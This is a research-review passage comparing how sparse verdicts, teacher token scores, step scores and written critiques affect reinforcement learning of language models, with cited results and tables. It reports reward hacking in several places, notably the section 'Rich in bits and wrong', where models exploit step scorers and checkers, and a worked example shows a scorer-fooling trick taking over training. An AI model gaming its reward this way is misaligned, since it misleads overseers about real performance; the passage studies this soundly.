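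Fine-tuning did more damage to other skills than reinforcement learning did, whereas it should have produced the broader gains if a shortage of bits caused narrowness. The fine-tuned Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics. The fine-tuned Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and beat the reinforcement learning versions on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it got worse in many other areas. Fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher, which may account for some of the forgetting. Earlier studies that Cheng and colleagues cite also found that reinforcement learning transfers more broadly than fine-tuning.

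Reinforcement learning did not always transfer well either. The two models trained on the same mathematics problems with the same number of attempts, yet their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. Qwen improved on BoxNet, a puzzle it had not trained on, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Gemma also solved more of these puzzles with 1,024 attempts but did worse with one. The bit count is the same for both models, so it cannot predict which skills will improve.

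Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account in which training on one kind of problem changes how often the model picks each strategy. The change carries over to other problems in proportion to how much the model's internal representations of them overlap with those of the training problems. Suppose mathematics training raises the odds of an analytic solution over an exhaustive search tenfold, and a coding problem has an overlap of one half with the training problems. The odds on the coding problem then rise by 10^0.5, or 3.2 times. If the odds were even before training, the model now chooses the analytic solution 76% of the time. That helps if the coding problem needs an analytic solution and hurts if it needs a search.

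The Qwen model's answers show such a shift, though they don't prove the mechanism. Across 240 questions, with up to 16 answers per question from each model, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but the base model may just use those strategies rarely.

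Ord's hypothesis could still be right about pretraining, which covers thousands of subjects at once and supplies far more bits. Ordinary web text has both advantages, and none of these experiments separates their effects. Doing so would require runs on the same tasks that differ only in how many bits each episode provides.

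## Does learning speed up when an episode carries more feedback?

Several experiments since 2025 come close to testing this by changing how much feedback an episode carries while keeping the model and tasks roughly the same. If reinforcement learning is slow because it gets too few bits, extra feedback should speed it up more or less in proportion. Critics of the bit count expect the gain to depend more on whether the feedback is correct and whether it is applied to the tokens that affected the outcome.

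The memorisation test in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* is the cleanest comparison, though it is very small. The table shows how many episodes the network needed to learn a random number between 1 and N when it saw the number and when it received only a right-or-wrong signal on its guess. The last column gives the ratio predicted by counting bits, which is log₂ N bits for seeing the number divided by H(1/N) bits for the signal on a random guess.

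| N | Number shown | Pass or fail | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 431 |

The measured ratios are all within a factor of 1.5 of the predicted ones. The figures are rough, since the post lists 60 runs but ten repeats of each of its nine conditions would make 90.

A third version of the network received a score for how close its guess was. If the score reveals the exact distance, a single guess leaves at most two candidates, so this feedback carries nearly as many bits as the number itself. Yet the network needed about 7,000 episodes when N was 10, and had not succeeded after 10,000 when N was 100 or 500. The post attributes this to reward hacking, meaning that the network learned to collect partial credit for near misses. A policy gradient may also be unable to do the subtraction that turns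 a distance into an answer, and only make near guesses more likely. Under either explanation, the update did not use the information available in the score.

### A teacher that scores every token

The largest reported gain from denser feedback comes from *on-policy distillation*. Here the model in training, called the student, writes the attempt itself instead of copying a stronger model's solutions, and the stronger model, the teacher, calculates how probable it would have found each token. The training program then gives every token its own advantage,

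Aₜ = log p_teacher(token t) − log p_student(token t).

If both models give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero. If the student gave a token 40% and the teacher 5%, the advantage is −3 bits.

Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student model treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher model's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed from everything before it. A single pass/fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

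By the post's version of the bit count, distillation teaches a number of bits proportional to the length of the episode. To measure the gain, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath with reinforcement learning, then used that model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its AIME score, and the copy matched it in fewer than 10. According to the post, distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation.

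Much of the saving in computation has little to do with information. A teacher can score an unfinished attempt, whereas reinforcement learning has to run each attempt to the end before there is an answer to check. Distillation also worked with much smaller batches, which Thinking Machines Lab attributes to the extra bits reducing gradient noise. The number of steps fell by a factor of ten at most, even though an attempt of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores instead of one. Many of those scores were probably close to zero, since student and teacher started from the same base model.

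The saving leaves out the 70 steps that produced the teacher. With those steps included, distillation takes 1% to 2% more training than the reinforcement learning run it was meant to improve on. Distillation therefore saves training only for someone who already has the teacher or wants to train many students from it.

The experiment also added no new information about mathematics. As with R1-Zero, an engineer could rebuild the teacher from a list of the verdicts in its training, so its token scores cannot contain more about the right answers than that list does. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to search, and that distillation is a shortcut for copying a strategy that has already been found. This fits the bit count well, because collecting the verdicts was the slow part, and the experiment does not show that anyone could have found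 the strategy faster.

The gains look better when the teacher already exists. The post cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In the company's own version, distillation took a model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps, with the teacher's scoring using about half of the computation. Training on answers a teacher had already written would have taken an estimated 9 times as much computation to reach 70%, or about 30 times as much if the teacher first had to write them. The estimate extrapolates a trend, and neither figure compares distillation with reinforcement learning.

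Frontier companies now use distillation too. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, each with its own training pipeline. Distillation combines what the teachers have learned, but it doesn't remove the expense of training them.

### Scoring the steps of an attempt

Scoring each step of the reasoning gives more feedback than a single verdict and less than a score on every token. The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a neural network trained on labelled examples to judge whether a step is correct.

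DeepSeek tried scoring intermediate steps early in its work on R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several projects developed, reports that the company stopped because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a neural scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the scorer needs its own retraining pipeline.

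"Inevitably" may be too strong, because the way the training program turns step scores into credit makes a large difference. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared two rules for doing this. The usual one credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Theirs credits each step up to the worst one with the worst score, and gives later steps nothing. Suppose a wrong solution has four steps, with scores between −1 and 1:

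| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (the error) | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The sum rewards the opening steps of a failed solution. It also grows with length, so ten filler steps scored at 0.5 each would add 5 to the credit of the steps before them but would not change the minimum.

The researchers trained three Qwen models with a scorer that had learned from human judgements of individual reasoning steps. With the sum of the step scores, training collapsed almost at once. In one typical failure, the model wrote preliminary thoughts and never solved the problem. With the minimum step score, the models did about as well as with pass-or-fail verdicts, in about 30% of the training steps. Their best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on step scores plus a small share of true verdicts.

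Both rules used the same scorer, so the collapse must come from where they assigned credit. The cause of the threefold gain over verdicts is less certain, because the minimum rule places blame better than a verdict does and the scorer also adds information from its human labels.

In a small 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis compared several kinds of feedback by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH in 54 runs, with adapters of five ranks and with full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on 100 held-out problems, where the untrained model scored 37.5%.

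| Feedback | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per attempt | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| A score per step, at its best point | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| A teacher's score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Gernitis expected denser feedback to need a larger adapter, but found that rank 1 was enough in every case. His claim that this refutes the link between bits and capacity goes too far, because each run had only 1,600 attempts, the accuracies have an error of about 5 points, and a model does not have to store all the bits that a scorer supplies.

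The order of the rows matters more here, because the sparsest feedback did best. The verdicts were based on the right answer, while the teacher's scores rewarded only resemblance to the teacher. The teacher wrote about 3,200 tokens per answer when it had room, but the students were limited to 1,536, so imitating it pushed them towards hitting the limit. The test is therefore a poor guide to distillation in general.

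The step scores failed in the way *Stop Summation* describes. The program split the text into steps at every line break and summed their scores, and the advantages varied about nine times as much as with a teacher. Accuracy peaked between training steps 20 and 40. Then the answers grew until they hit the length limit without giving a result, and accuracy fell to zero by about training step 80.

### Rich in bits and wrong

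A dense reward signal can carry many bits about the scorer but few about the task. The bounds for graded and per-token rewards limit how much an update can learn from a score, whatever that score measures. If the scorer gives higher scores to long answers, every score contains information about that bias, and the policy gradient reinforces length as readily as correctness.

A trick that fools the scorer can take over even if it starts out rare. Suppose honest attempts pass half the time and one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that always passes but never solves the problem. Training only on the attempts that pass doubles the odds of the trick in each round, as it doubled the odds of a long answer in the multiplication example. After ten rounds, the trick accounts for about half of all attempts. The measured pass rate has risen from 50% to 75%, while the share of attempts that solve the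 problem has fallen to 25%.

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the score from a step scorer trained on 10,000 rollouts kept rising on validation tasks while the agent's actual success rate peaked and then declined. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model learned to write one sensible opening step and stop. Retraining the scorer ended this behavior, but the model then exploited the new scorer by packing its entire solution into one long step.

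Models can exploit verdicts too. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found that long, repetitive answers which the checker wrongly accepted could ruin a training run within five updates. But a checker that compares a number with the right answer has far fewer weaknesses to exploit than a neural network that scores every step.

A teacher's token scores are safer, because a student can get a good score only by writing what the teacher would probably write. But the scores can still emphasize the wrong tokens. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that student and teacher may disagree most about tokens that differ only in style. A single verdict on the whole episode gives sparser feedback, but it is less biased.

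### Feedback in words

Written feedback avoids the need for a neural scorer, or at least for its numbers. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the error messages that programming tests already produce. Their method, SDPO, makes the model its own teacher:

1. The model writes an attempt, and the tests return their output, such as a division by zero on line 73.
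2. The training program adds this output to the prompt, along with a correct solution if another attempt in the group found one.
3. The same model recalculates the probability of every token in its original attempt, now with the feedback in view.
4. Tokens that have become less likely receive blame, and tokens that have become more likely receive credit.

In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback asked it to leave out n. The probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range. The extra computation is one more pass over the existing text, which takes little compute compared with generating it.

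Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 48.8% on 131 recent programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Half of the tests used for the final score had also supplied feedback during training. GRPO also received verdicts from those tests, but a method that reads the tests' messages could benefit more from the overlap.

The researchers also varied what the model saw in step 2, which helps to separate extra bits from better placement. These are accuracies after 60 training steps:

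| Feedback added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5% |

A solution the model wrote itself adds only one piece of outside information, the verdict that it passed. The test output adds more, and including it with the solutions raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Another comparison averaged the token scores into a single number for the whole attempt, so that credit was no more precise than in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and scoring the tokens separately did even better, so both the extra information and the more precise credit helped.

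Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a verdict. Over five subjects and two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO won three of the ten comparisons. SDPO probably collected more verdicts, because each run had five hours and its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. The gain may therefore not come from placement alone, even though both methods learned from verdicts.

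The case for extra bits is strongest when a verdict carries almost no information. On nine programming questions, the base model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, so a verdict on one attempt carried less than 0.006 bits. Within 2,750 attempts, repeated sampling solved these questions 41.5% of the time and SDPO 53.2%. SDPO solved one question in 321 attempts that the other methods never solved. However, SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret its errors, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

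Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used written critiques instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted a task, Qwen3-235B criticised the attempt, and the smaller model tried again. Users will not supply critiques, so the aim was to improve the first attempt. One method trains the model to produce its improved second attempt straight away. Another adds the critiques to the loss, so that the model learns to predict them, which is the kind of training that Schulman and his colleagues left outside their one-bit bound. Accuracies are for a single attempt without a critique:

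| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Learning the second attempt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

GRPO with the critiques only added to the prompt scored 35.2% on the logic puzzle, no better than GRPO without them. The critiques were in the trajectory, but the update made little use of them. The gains were much smaller on mathematics, and the researchers suggest that feedback helps most when the test closely resembles the training tasks.

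To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, they replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked clearly less well on both the logic puzzle and MATH500. This is the best-controlled evidence that extra bits help a language model learn, since the training method stayed the same. However, a much larger model wrote the critiques, so part of the gain may be a form of distillation.

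In Song and colleagues' method, the model writes its second attempts after reading a critique, so an unbiased update for the first attempt needs the same kind of correction as asynchronous generation. The update has to weight each second attempt by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Over a long text, this ratio varies enormously. Dropping the weights makes the update wrong on average but far less noisy, and it gave better and more stable training from the same critiques.

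The choice of baseline also mattered. If critiques make 95% of second attempts succeed, all eight attempts in a group will succeed about two thirds of the time, and subtracting the group's average score will leave no signal in those cases. Subtracting the average score of the first attempts preserves the signal, and it also worked better.

### Which side the results favour

The best evidence for the bit count comes from comparisons in which only the information changed. Learning was faster when the learner was shown the number than when it got only a verdict, by about the predicted ratio. Detailed critiques worked better than a bare "correct" or "incorrect", and test output helped most where verdicts carried almost no information. The distillation speed-up also fits the count, but it measures how fast a student can copy what a teacher has already learned, and the teacher still had to learn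 it from verdicts.

The results on credit and noise support the critics. One set of step scores produced either a collapse or a threefold gain, depending on how the program added them up, and the model learned more from the same critiques once the update stopped correcting for bias. Where both sides could claim a gain, as with SDPO, the ablations support both. Outside the toy task, no experiment showed a gain in proportion to the amount of feedback. Hundreds or thousands of scores per attempt cut the number of training steps by a factor of ten at most, and in the Stanford project they produced a worse model than a single verdict did.
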